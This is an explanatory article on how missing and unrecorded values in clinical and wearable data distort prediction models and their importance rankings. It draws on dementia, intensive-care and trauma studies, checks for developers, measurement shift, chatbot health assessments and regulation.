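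Researchers have also made the opposite mistake of reading a hospital routine as biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff testing sicker patients more often. Every value in the pattern is a real measurement, so no missing values are involved.

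Leaving out patients with sparse records doesn't solve the problem either. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the standard scale anaesthetists use to rate a patient's health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A study that requires a minimum number of results will therefore select sicker patients, and its ranking of variable importance will reflect those patients.

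Filling in missing values may not hide which tests were done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate neural network to fill gaps in a panel of 39 blood measurements before making predictions, and notes that the prediction model can still partly infer which values staff had measured.

### ITU-DESC: a dementia score that hides its blanks

Research cohorts assess participants according to a plan, not because a doctor suspects illness, so missing values might be expected to be less related to health. Kavaklı and Tek (2026) tested this in *ITU-DESC* while building a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, the British health study. Their data cover 500,410 people without dementia when they joined, of whom 11,380 (2.3%) developed it over a typical follow-up of 16.6 years.

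Kavaklı and Tek wanted the model to learn from the values of people's measurements, not from which measurements had been taken. They therefore replaced each missing value with a random draw from the recorded values of the same variable, so someone without a vitamin D result got that of a randomly chosen participant who had one. They rejected more sophisticated methods, which estimate a missing value from the person's other data, because the estimates could carry over the patterns of measurement that the random draws were meant to hide.

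Some missing values were stored as numbers and had to be identified before the draws. UK Biobank codes answers such as "do not know" as negative numbers, which a tree model would treat as very low amounts. Recoding these answers as missing created almost four million new blanks. In a card-matching memory game, a completion time of zero means that the participant didn't finish. If these zeros had been left in, the people who didn't finish would have looked like the fastest players.

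A missing age at death for a participant's mother usually means that she is still alive, so filling it in with a random draw would have recorded a death that had not happened. Kavaklı and Tek instead gave living mothers a special value below the normal range.

#### From 7,977 candidates to 38 predictors

The model started with 7,977 candidate variables. A selection program compared each variable's SHAP score with the scores of shuffled copies, which can appear important only by chance, and kept the variables that consistently scored higher. Because different random draws could change the result, the researchers ran the procedure ten times.

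Each of the ten runs kept between 40 and 59 variables. Together they selected 120 different variables, but only 29 appeared in all ten. A study that filled in its missing values only once would have reported one of these lists, with no sign that another draw would have produced a different one. Kavaklı and Tek kept the 38 variables that appeared in at least eight runs.

The final model had a ROC AUC (the chance of ranking a random case above a random non-case) of 0.853 on 50,041 people held back for testing. Age alone reached 0.799, and the strongest competing score, UKB-DRP, reached 0.841 when given the same random draws.

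#### What the blanks predicted

The blanks turned out to be informative in this cohort too. Age was complete for everyone. Each of the other 37 predictors was missing more often among people who later developed dementia, and for 33 of them the link remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation, ethnicity, and the year and place of assessment. Some examples:

| Predictor | Missing, later dementia | Missing, no dementia | Adjusted odds ratio |
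|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the second memory game | 10.2% | 3.8% | 2.12 |
| Years of mobile phone use | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1.82 |
| Peak breathing flow | 14.4% | 9.7% | 1.18 |
| Vitamin D | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.14 |
| Copies of the *APOE* ε4 risk gene | 19.7% | 17.7% | 1.07 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of dementia in people missing a value with the odds in people who have one. Missing values are most strongly associated with dementia for tests and questions that the participant had to complete, and least strongly for laboratory work, where a blank depends more on the study's procedures. Dementia was about twice as common among people with three or four missing predictors (3.61%) as among those with none (1.76%). The rate was lower (3.01%) among people with five or more missing predictors, most of whom had no blood results.

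#### How much the ranking changed

Hiding the blanks could have changed the ranking, so Kavaklı and Tek retrained the model on the same 38 variables with the blanks left in. Their software, CatBoost, treats a blank as smaller than any recorded value, so a single cutoff can separate blanks from recorded values, as in the lactate example.

The same six variables ranked highest under both policies: age, a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease, long-standing illness, the number of medicines taken, the liver enzyme AST, and *APOE* ε4. Grip strength and having a mother with dementia stayed near the bottom. Most changes were shifts of a few places in the middle of the list. The largest was for years of mobile phone use, which fell from 25th to 34th when the blanks were left in.

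This is good evidence that informative blanks don't always distort a ranking much. It comes from half a million people and a model whose data had real gaps, whereas most of the larger distortions described so far come from calculations or deliberate deletion. Mobile phone use also fell in the ranking, although an informative blank would be expected to add to its variable's score. Scores in the lower half of a long list are often close together, so small changes in other variables' scores could have caused the fall.

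But the top variables had few missing values. Five of the top six were recorded for at least 93% of participants, and *APOE* ε4 for 82%, so neither policy could change much. Hospital tests can be missing for far more patients, as was assumed in the lactate example.

The 38 variables were also selected with the blanks hidden, so a variable that predicts dementia mainly through its blanks would have been left out of both rankings. A stricter comparison would repeat the selection from all 7,977 candidates with the blanks left in and count how many of the 38 are selected again.

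### The case for letting a model use the blanks

Many statisticians would advise against hiding missing values in a prediction model. Kavaklı and Tek cite Josse and colleagues, who recommend a form of native missing-value handling for tree models that treats a missing value as its own category. It works whether or not missingness is informative, so the analyst doesn't need to know why values are missing. According to Digitale and colleagues, *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* also found that native handling gave the best predictions in real health records and required the least computation.

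There is also a theoretical argument that when missing values carry information about the outcome, filling each one with a single value cannot lead to the best possible predictions unless the model is also given a record of which values were missing. Kavaklı and Tek accept this and list it as a limitation of their own approach.

Agniel and colleagues argue, more practically, that a test ordered at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, the patient's complaint and the physical examination, most of which the record doesn't otherwise contain. Discarding this information as noise would be wasteful for a model that estimates risk in the same hospital.

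On the dementia data, UKB-DRP reached a ROC AUC of 0.847 with its original native handling of missing values, compared with 0.841 with random draws in their place. This small gain roughly halves ITU-DESC's lead, but it can't be credited entirely to informative blanks. Random draws add noise, and a model that can't distinguish drawn values from real ones relies less on both. Native handling avoids this problem even when the blanks don't help predict the outcome.

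Filling in missing values with random draws distorts individual predictions more than the averages indicate. *APOE* ε4 status was unknown for 88,961 participants, and 28.5% of people with a result carry at least one copy. Random draws would therefore record about 25,000 untested people as carriers, and a SHAP explanation would attribute higher risk to a variant they may not have.

The argument for hiding from a model which values are missing is that it should then perform better in places with different measurement practices. This is a reasonable expectation, but it has not yet been shown. The people in the test set came from the same cohort as those in the training set, and the shares with missing values were almost identical, which favors a model that uses missingness to predict the outcome. Only a test in another population could show whether hiding it helps.

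### Intensive care and live prediction

Intensive care is a hard test for both views because staff measure patients constantly and a useful model has to update its prediction as new measurements arrive. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) trained neural networks on 48,336 intensive-care records, with and without variables indicating whether each input was measured.

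When the models were given each patient's entire record, the extra variables improved the ROC AUC by between 1.2% and 7.7%, depending on the outcome. The largest benefit was in identifying unusually short or long stays, where average precision, a measure of how well a model picks out the rarer group, rose from 0.173 to 0.368. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it rose only from 0.537 to 0.547. But the sepsis models were tested in a different hospital system from the one that supplied the training data, so at least some of the information in the missing values carried over to the new system.

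The benefit disappeared when the models had to predict sepsis every hour, using only the data available by then. The model with the extra variables detected some cases earlier but raised more false alarms, and its ROC AUC was 0.9% lower than that of the model without them. One likely reason is that a complete record includes tests doctors ordered after they began to suspect sepsis. These orders help identify patients with sepsis afterwards, but many haven't been placed yet when a warning would be useful.

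Singh and colleagues also describe a public competition in 2019 to predict sepsis early, in which the organisers kept the data from one of three hospital systems secret. Scores dropped substantially on the secret data, and they dropped more for entries that used elaborate measures of missingness than for those that used a simple yes/no variable or none. The competitors' models differed in other ways too, so this is a reason for caution about elaborate measures but doesn't show that they caused the larger drop.

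#### Filling blanks in real time

A model in clinical use must fill in a patient's missing values before the outcome is known, using a method learned from earlier patients. But multiple imputation has to use the outcome to preserve the importance a variable would have in complete data. The imputation method that suits a bedside model is therefore wrong for a study of physiology, even if both use the same records.

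The comparison by Digitale and colleagues imitated live use in children on ventilators. The models used data from four-hour windows to predict whether a child could successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later. They were trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. In the original data, 18.2% of values were missing, ranging from under 1% for pulse to 77% for white blood cell counts. The researchers filled these gaps, then removed values from the completed dataset to create 300 versions with about half, the same or twice the original amount of missing data.

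Carrying the last value forward was generally the best filling method, improving results over the others by an average of 1.28% (range −0.07% to 7.2%). Boosted trees that were given the data with the blanks left in did almost as well on balanced accuracy. Mean imputation also did well with boosted trees but worse with a linear model, as one would expect if trees use the repeated fill value as a sign that the measurement is missing.

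The number of missing values affected the predictions more than the mechanism that made them missing. This is reassuring for a hospital that doesn't know why its values are missing, but the experiment used formulas to decide which values were missing. The formulas could take the outcome into account, but they couldn't reproduce a doctor's reaction to how a child looks. The experiment also covered only one intensive-care unit, and it measured the accuracy of the predictions, not the importance of the variables.

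Carrying values forward affects explanations of the model because it hides when tests were done. Once a child has had one white cell count, every later window contains a number, and nothing in the input shows whether the count was taken an hour ago or yesterday. This hides later orders almost as well as random draws do, while keeping a plausible value for the patient. It also discards the time since the last test, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests that Agniel and colleagues could study in pairs.

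Digitale and colleagues left out variables that indicate whether a value was missing, because a change in hospital practice could make them misleading. They note that models with built-in handling of missing values may use the same patterns without explicit variables for them, and advise hospitals using such models to watch for changes in which values are missing.

### When a blank is sound evidence

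Whether a prediction model should use the fact that a value is missing depends on why it is missing, and the dementia study has values missing for several reasons. When the mother's age at death is missing because she is alive, the gap means the same thing in any country, so using it is sound. A missing *APOE* result mostly reflects how the study processed its samples. The weak link between a missing result and dementia may not exist elsewhere, so a model should not rely on it.

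The unfinished memory game is the difficult case because failing to finish may itself be an early symptom of dementia. If so, a missing time is a better warning than many of the recorded times. Of the people who later developed dementia, 1,155 had no time for the second game and were assigned times drawn at random from other participants. But a time may also be missing because the person ran late or disliked the touchscreen. Kavaklı and Tek hid all of these blanks because they couldn't reliably separate the reasons in advance. A study that records the reason can do better by entering "tried and did not finish" as a result and hiding only the other blanks.

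A doctor's order for a test is sound evidence only if it exists when the model runs and doctors keep ordering the test for the same reasons. Suppose the hospital in the lactate example starts testing all 1,000 patients on arrival. The tree trained on the worthless test sends everyone down the "yes" branch and gives each patient a 20% risk, so it predicts 200 deaths when 56 will occur.

Using the model can also change the testing habits its predictions depend on. If doctors see a low predicted risk and decide not to order lactate, the field stays blank, and the blank keeps the predicted risk low. The blank then reflects the model's earlier prediction instead of a doctor's independent judgement, and a patient who is getting worse may go untested for longer.

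## How clinicians read such explanations and what to check before and after deployment

A doctor can still protect an untested patient by noticing the missing result and distrusting the low predicted risk. Little research has looked at how doctors treat missing inputs when they use a model. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, asked clinicians at French trauma centres, who often have to act before laboratory results arrive, about this.

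### What French trauma clinicians said about missing values

The researchers contacted 214 clinicians at 29 centres in July and August 2024. According to the latest version of the paper, 55 responded, of whom 20 completed the 41-question survey. Most were doctors in anaesthesia or intensive care.

The main part of the survey described one patient who might be in haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous fall in blood flow caused by bleeding. One of the patient's five inputs was missing. Respondents saw three models of similar accuracy: a risk score that adds up points, a logistic regression and a decision tree. All three are simple enough to understand without SHAP values.

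The researchers told respondents the average haemoglobin level in the dataset. Almost all of the 23 who answered this part said it didn't affect their decision. "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value," one wrote. Their response is consistent with the algebra, since an input filled with its mean has a SHAP value of zero in a linear model.

Most respondents preferred to estimate the missing value from the rest of the clinical picture and their own experience, which the paper calls implicit imputation. Some assume the worst to avoid underestimating the risk, and others leave a score unfinished if a key value is missing. One suggested using a different clotting test when the usual one isn't available.

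Their choices among formal methods are harder to interpret. Respondents picked multiple imputation in fewer than 10% of cases, and several explained that they couldn't justify a decision based on an algorithm they didn't understand. But they picked mean imputation in about 35% to 40% of cases for risk scores and decision trees, even though they had dismissed the average haemoglobin as irrelevant. Surrogate splits, which use a related variable when the original is missing, such as blood pressure in place of haemoglobin, were about as popular. Some respondents also chose surrogate splits for the risk score and the logistic regression, which have no splits, so unfamiliarity with the methods probably explains some of the answers.

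The survey of 23 clinicians was too small to show whether clinicians trust the risk score or the decision tree more. Fifteen said they "almost" trusted the risk score, and 13 fully or almost trusted the decision tree. Allowing for chance, the share of similar clinicians who would say the same could be anywhere from 45% to 81% for the risk score and from 37% to 74% for the tree. The evidence that clinicians reject the average haemoglobin is stronger. If the "almost all" who rejected it were 21 of the 23, the range is 73% to 98%.

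These ranges don't account for who chose to respond. Fewer than one in ten of the clinicians contacted completed the survey, and Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may differ from the rest. They also sort the respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI, but the largest group, of 20 people, left so many questions blank that the researchers suggest excluding it. To form the groups, they filled in missing answers, and for multiple-choice questions they used the most common answer, which is close to the method respondents had rejected for haemoglobin.

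Stempfle and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on imputation and more on models that handle missing values natively, which would spare clinicians from having to trust an imputed value. But native handling also gave an uninformative lactate result a high importance score, because the model used the fact that a doctor had ordered the test, and the score attributed that effect to the result. Clinicians who prefer such a model would still need the explanation to show separately how much of the predicted risk comes from the test being ordered and how much comes from its result.

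One survey respondent asked for every filled-in value to be clearly marked and shown with its uncertainty, so that a doctor can compare the predictions with and without that value. Developers could do this for any model, but the survey didn't test whether it leads to better decisions. The survey also covered predictions for one patient rather than importance rankings, so we can't tell from it how clinicians would read a bar chart of SHAP scores.

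### Checks before anyone relies on a ranking

A bar chart of importance scores usually doesn't show which scores are based on real measurements. Developers can find out with a few checks, most of which need only the data they already have.

#### Coverage and separate scores

The easiest check is to print each input's coverage beside its score, overall and separately for records with and without the outcome. The developer then recalculates the score using only records in which the input has a real value. The table shows invented results for a linear model that predicts low glucose at night. Lows occur on a fifth of nights, and blanks are filled with the mean.

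| Input | Score, all nights | Coverage, all nights | Coverage, nights with a low | Coverage, other nights | Score, measured nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime glucose | 3.8 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4.0 |
| Carbohydrate at dinner | 1.8 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Last night's sleep | 1.2 | 40% | 24% | 44% | 3.0 |
| Exercise, from a watch | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Sleep ranks third overall but second on the nights when the watch measured it, so its lower overall rank comes from missing data. Sleep data are also missing more often before a low, so the gaps themselves contain information about the outcome. This model can't use that information because mean imputation fills the gaps with the average.

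Sleep's score on measured nights isn't the score it would get if everyone wore the watch every night. People who wear a watch to bed may differ from those who don't, just as the COVID-19 patients with complete test results were much sicker than the rest.

The developer should also calculate a score for the filled-in records alone. That score must be zero in this linear model, but a large score in a tree model would show that the model responds to the blanks. For permutation importance, the developer shuffles values separately within the measured and filled-in records.

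None of this helps with the exercise row, because the watch stores a zero when it fails to detect a workout, so coverage is 100% whatever the detection rate. For such inputs, the developer should report a detection rate estimated from a second source, or state that it is unknown.

#### The ranking under two missing-data policies

A developer can separate the importance of an input's value from the importance of whether it was recorded by training the model twice, once with the blanks visible and once with random draws in their place, and comparing the input rankings. Kavaklı and Tek did this for their dementia score, and the top six inputs stayed the same.

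Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, explain why the two models can disagree without either being wrong. One estimates the chance of the outcome given only the recorded values, and the other also uses the pattern of blanks:

missingness-unconditional: Pr(Y | X observed)

missingness-conditional: Pr(Y | X observed, M)

Y is the outcome and M indicates which inputs are missing. For example, a patient may arrive at an emergency department with a possible brain injury. Doctors want to know whether the patient takes blood thinners, but a patient with a severe injury may be unable to tell them.

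Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a severe brain injury. Doctors obtain a medication history from 20 of these 100 and from 810 of the other 900. Of the 170 patients without a history, 80 have the injury, so a model that uses the missing history as an input estimates their risk at 47%. A model that doesn't use it estimates their risk at 10%, the average for all patients. Only 20 of the 830 patients with a history have the injury, so having a recorded history lowers the estimated risk to 2.4%.

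To isolate the effect of the blanks, suppose also that blood thinners do not affect the risk. Medication then has a SHAP score of 12.6 percentage points in the model that uses the blanks and zero in the model that doesn't. From a gap that large, the developer can conclude that medication's ranking reflects who could answer the question rather than the medicine's effect.

The two estimates also require different assumptions. Catoire and colleagues show that a suitable method can learn the missingness-conditional risk whatever the reason values are missing. Multiple imputation aims to estimate the missingness-unconditional risk, which may not be recoverable from the data if missingness depends on something unrecorded. The variable ranking that ignores which values were missing therefore requires stronger assumptions, even though it seems closer to the biology.

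Before comparing policies, the developer should retrain each model several times with different random seeds. If a variable's rank usually changes by three places between seeds, a three-place change between policies is little evidence that the policy made a difference.

#### Thinning a good record and withholding a device

The test proposed earlier for insulin and meals works for any two inputs when one is recorded better than the other. The developer degrades the better record until it is as poor as the other, retrains the model and compares the importance of the two inputs again. For example, if a pump records every insulin dose and a food log captures 60% of meals, the developer replaces a random 40% of the doses with zeros, without marking them as missing, and checks how much more important insulin still appears than meals after retraining.

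If the better record is itself incomplete, the developer should keep a share of its events equal to the poor source's detection rate divided by the better source's. To imitate a source that records 30% of events using one that records 90%, the developer keeps a third of the second source's events. Real misses also aren't random, and people probably forget snacks more often than dinners, so the developer should repeat the test and delete mainly the smallest doses.

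Removing inputs one at a time can hide how much a model depends on a device. In the earlier example with two overlapping heart-rate inputs, removing either one lowered explained variation by only 1.3 points. But both come from the same watch, and if its battery runs out, the model loses all 50.3 points. To detect this dependence, the developer removes all columns from one device, app or laboratory together and retrains the model.

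The developer should also test the existing model without that source, because a hospital can't retrain it whenever a device fails. *SHIFT* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model trained on 197 genomic inputs had to predict survival for US lung cancer patients who had no data for 175 of them. Hiding a varying share of inputs at random during training made the model more robust to this loss. The same training could prepare a model for a watch left on its charger, but it wouldn't help with workouts stored as zeros.

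#### An interval for the difference between two ranks

Readers of a ranking care about its order, so the developer should calculate an interval for the difference between neighbouring scores as well as for each score. Multiple imputation provides an interval for the difference. Suppose an analyst fills in the missing values five times, and input A's score minus input B's is 0.09, −0.02, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.01. The average difference is 0.05.

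The variance between the five differences is 0.00295. If the variance within each dataset is 0.001, the formula for multiple imputation gives a total variance of 0.001 + 1.2 × 0.00295 = 0.0045, and so a standard error of 0.067. The standard error is larger than the difference itself, so the order of A and B is uncertain. An analyst who filled the gaps only once and got the fourth dataset would report a difference of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.03, and would wrongly conclude that A is clearly more important.

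Golchian and Wright's simulations showed the same problem with single imputation. But even a good interval does not reflect the error from storing a forgotten meal as zero grams.

### When the recording changes but the patients don't

A ranking that passes every check at deployment can be out of date a month later. Missingness shift, a change in what is recorded and for whom, can follow a new form, a new testing policy or a software update. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for the clinical version, in which staff change what they record and when, while the patients and the link between their health and the outcome stay the same.

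#### A watch that becomes better at detecting exercise

Suppose people exercise on 30% of days, and exercise adds 1 unit to an outcome that is otherwise zero. A developer trains a model while the watch detects 30% of workouts. Exercise is recorded on 9% of days, and the model correctly predicts 1 for these. On another 21% of days, the watch misses a workout. These days look the same as rest days in the data, so the model predicts 0.21 ÷ 0.91 = 0.23 for every day without recorded exercise.

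A software update now raises the detection rate to 90%.

| | Before the update | After, same model | After, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that show exercise | 9% | 27% | 27% |
| Prediction if the record shows exercise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if it doesn't | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Average prediction | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Importance score of exercise | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The old model's average prediction is now 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.23 = 0.44. The average contribution it attributes to exercise has therefore risen from 0.30 to 0.44 of the effect of a workout, although nobody exercises more than before. The errors fall mainly on people who rested, because the model still adds 0.23 to their predictions to allow for unrecorded workouts, which are now rare.

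The importance score more than doubles even if nobody retrains the model. A hospital that compares the two rankings might conclude that exercise has become more important to its patients' health.

The hospital can detect the change by averaging each input's new SHAP values with their signs kept. For a linear model, this average is zero over the training data, but after the update it is +0.14 for exercise. In a model with many inputs, calculating the average for each one shows which inputs have shifted.

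#### Correcting the model without new outcomes

Zhou and colleagues show that an analyst can correct some models without knowing either detection rate. Exercise appeared in 9% of records before the update and 27% after it, so the detection rate tripled. The average outcome is still 0.30. Records that show exercise now account for 0.27 of that average, and the other 73% of records account for the remaining 0.03. The corrected prediction for a record without exercise is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.04, the same as in the retrained model.

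If the new software detects fewer workouts than the old, the analyst can instead use the thinning procedure by deleting workouts at random from the training data until the rates match, then retraining any type of model.

Both corrections assume that people exercise as often as they did before the update. If it arrives in spring, some of the extra workouts may be real. The best way to find out is to run the old and new software on the same raw signals. If that isn't possible, the developer can store the software version with each reading and compare people who have the update with people still waiting for it. A typed workout log can also help if patients' logging habits haven't changed.

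The corrections failed on real hospital data. Zhou and colleagues used records from two hospitals' intensive-care patients to predict death within 48 hours. When they moved a linear model from the second hospital to the first, the correction formula for linear models lowered its ROC AUC from 0.593 to 0.540. In the other direction, the formula lowered it from 0.576 to 0.556. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, and doctors don't choose tests at random, so the assumptions behind the correction were unlikely to hold.

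Storing missing data as missing is safer because it helps prevent the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best prediction for a given record stays the same when the rate of gaps changes, provided that each gap is flagged and that gaps occur at random or depend only on inputs recorded for everyone. A watch that stores "not worn" instead of zero steps therefore gives a flexible model some protection.

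Flagging missing values doesn't protect a model from changes in data collection if missingness helps predict the outcome. Suppose the emergency department in the brain-injury example connects to pharmacy records and obtains a medication history for everyone. The old model gives every patient with a history a risk of 2.4%, so it now predicts 24 severe brain injuries among 1,000 patients when there are 100. It underestimates risk most for the patients whose histories would previously have been missing.

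Software updates change wearable data in practice. Michigan Public (2026) advises listeners that new software may alter how a device tracks or displays their data. Detailed public cases are harder to find than theoretical discussions, and one of the clearest involves a newspaper columnist's wrist-worn device.

### A chatbot that graded a columnist's heart

In January 2026 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT access to ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He was testing a feature for connecting personal health data that OpenAI had announced that month in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reports that ChatGPT graded his heart health F, then raised the grade to D after he added his medical records. His doctor disagreed and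 said his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

ChatGPT warned Fowler of a "notable increase" in resting heart rate and advised seeing a doctor. When Fowler later plotted the data, resting heart rate changed sharply with each new watch. Apple says it keeps improving the measurement. The column doesn't establish whether the increase ChatGPT flagged came with a new watch, but charting the readings by device would have been the obvious first check.

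ChatGPT based much of its low grade on VO2 max, the greatest amount of oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and the Apple Watch only estimates it. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* compared the watch's estimates with laboratory tests in 30 people. The watch underestimated VO2 max by 6.07 mL/kg/min on average, with a 95% interval from 3.77 to 8.38. A constant underestimate would matter little for tracking one person's fitness over time, but it can lower a grade that compares the person with everyone else.

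In its explanation, the chatbot in effect ranked its inputs by importance. It put two watch measures, VO2 max and heart rate variability, near the top, although it also had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Such a ranking covers only the available inputs, so it can't identify a useful test that hasn't been done. The doctor ordered a further blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor that neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude had suggested measuring.

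The grades also varied when Fowler repeated the question, from F to B with ChatGPT and from C to B− with Claude. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. Both companies say their products don't replace doctors or provide a diagnosis. Fowler found ChatGPT useful for plotting data and for narrower questions, such as how having children had changed Fowler's activity.

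This is one person's experience with an early version that OpenAI had opened only to people on a waiting list, and later versions may do better. More people can now use the feature. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its release to US users in July, and *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that it reached Android phones in November.

Some users ask chatbots for something even closer to an importance ranking. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes an engineer in India who gave Claude a calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing stress. Claude named a "prime suspect", but coffee, stairs or the time of day could also have raised the engineer's heart rate at those meetings, and the calendar would not show any of them.

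Patients may have to interpret such answers without much help. In an American Medical Association survey, doctors saw clinical benefits in wearable data, but few said the data fit into their normal work (Olsen, 2026, *Physicians' wearable data use hampered by reimbursement, workflow barriers*).

### What reporting standards and regulators ask

Several standards for medical models cover missing data, but they focus more on predictions than on explanations. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for researchers who publish a clinical prediction model. They should report how they handled missing data and how users should deal with poor-quality or unavailable inputs when the model is in use. The checklist is reporting guidance, not law. Researchers can follow it by stating that they filled blanks with the mean, without showing how this affected the ranking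 of variables by importance.

PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge studies of prediction models. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* notes that they include how researchers handled missing data and whether each predictor is available when the model would be used.

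The question about availability should catch evening walks that a patient logged at 3 a.m. because of low blood sugar. Such entries can distort importance scores as well as accuracy, and a developer can check for this by deleting every entry time-stamped after the prediction. Reviewers already use PROBAST+AI for phone and wearable models, as in *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*. But none of PROBAST+AI's four areas is devoted to explanations, so a study could get a good rating and still publish a misleading ranking of variables.

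The EU AI Act goes further because it is law. According to *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), it requires datasets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their intended purpose. Developers must also document the quality of their data. The Act separately requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, they will apply from August 2027 at the earliest.

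Requiring data to be "complete" is a weak safeguard for logs and wearables, because a column that records every forgotten meal as zero has no blanks. Requiring data to be "free of errors" covers the problem in principle, but someone has to find the errors. Becker and colleagues offer a library of 60 measures of data quality, covering completeness, informative missingness, drift and the importance of inputs, among other things. They warn against judging data by a model's performance, which also depends on the model's design.

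Becker and colleagues' guide to measuring accuracy starts with whether a true reference value exists. If it doesn't, one option is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, with lower values taken as a sign of more reliable measurement. This could mislead a developer who applied it directly to recorded workouts. If people exercise on 30% of days, a perfect daily record has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A watch that records only 30% of those workouts produces a more predictable column, with an entropy of 0.44 bits, so it would look more reliable. Becker and colleagues caution that entropy must be interpreted in context, but developers have no good substitute for a second source when checking for missed events.

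In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still developing parts of its approach to medical devices that use AI. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no requirements, but the agency used it to request comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In October, Taylor (2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

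Monitoring after sale would reveal the effects of a detector update if manufacturers tracked detection rates and individual inputs as well as overall accuracy. Consumer assistants may not be monitored this way at all. In January 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency should "get out of the way" of AI innovation, except when products make medical or clinical claims without its review. OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that their assistants only provide information, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, though that information can include a grade, such as an F for heart health.
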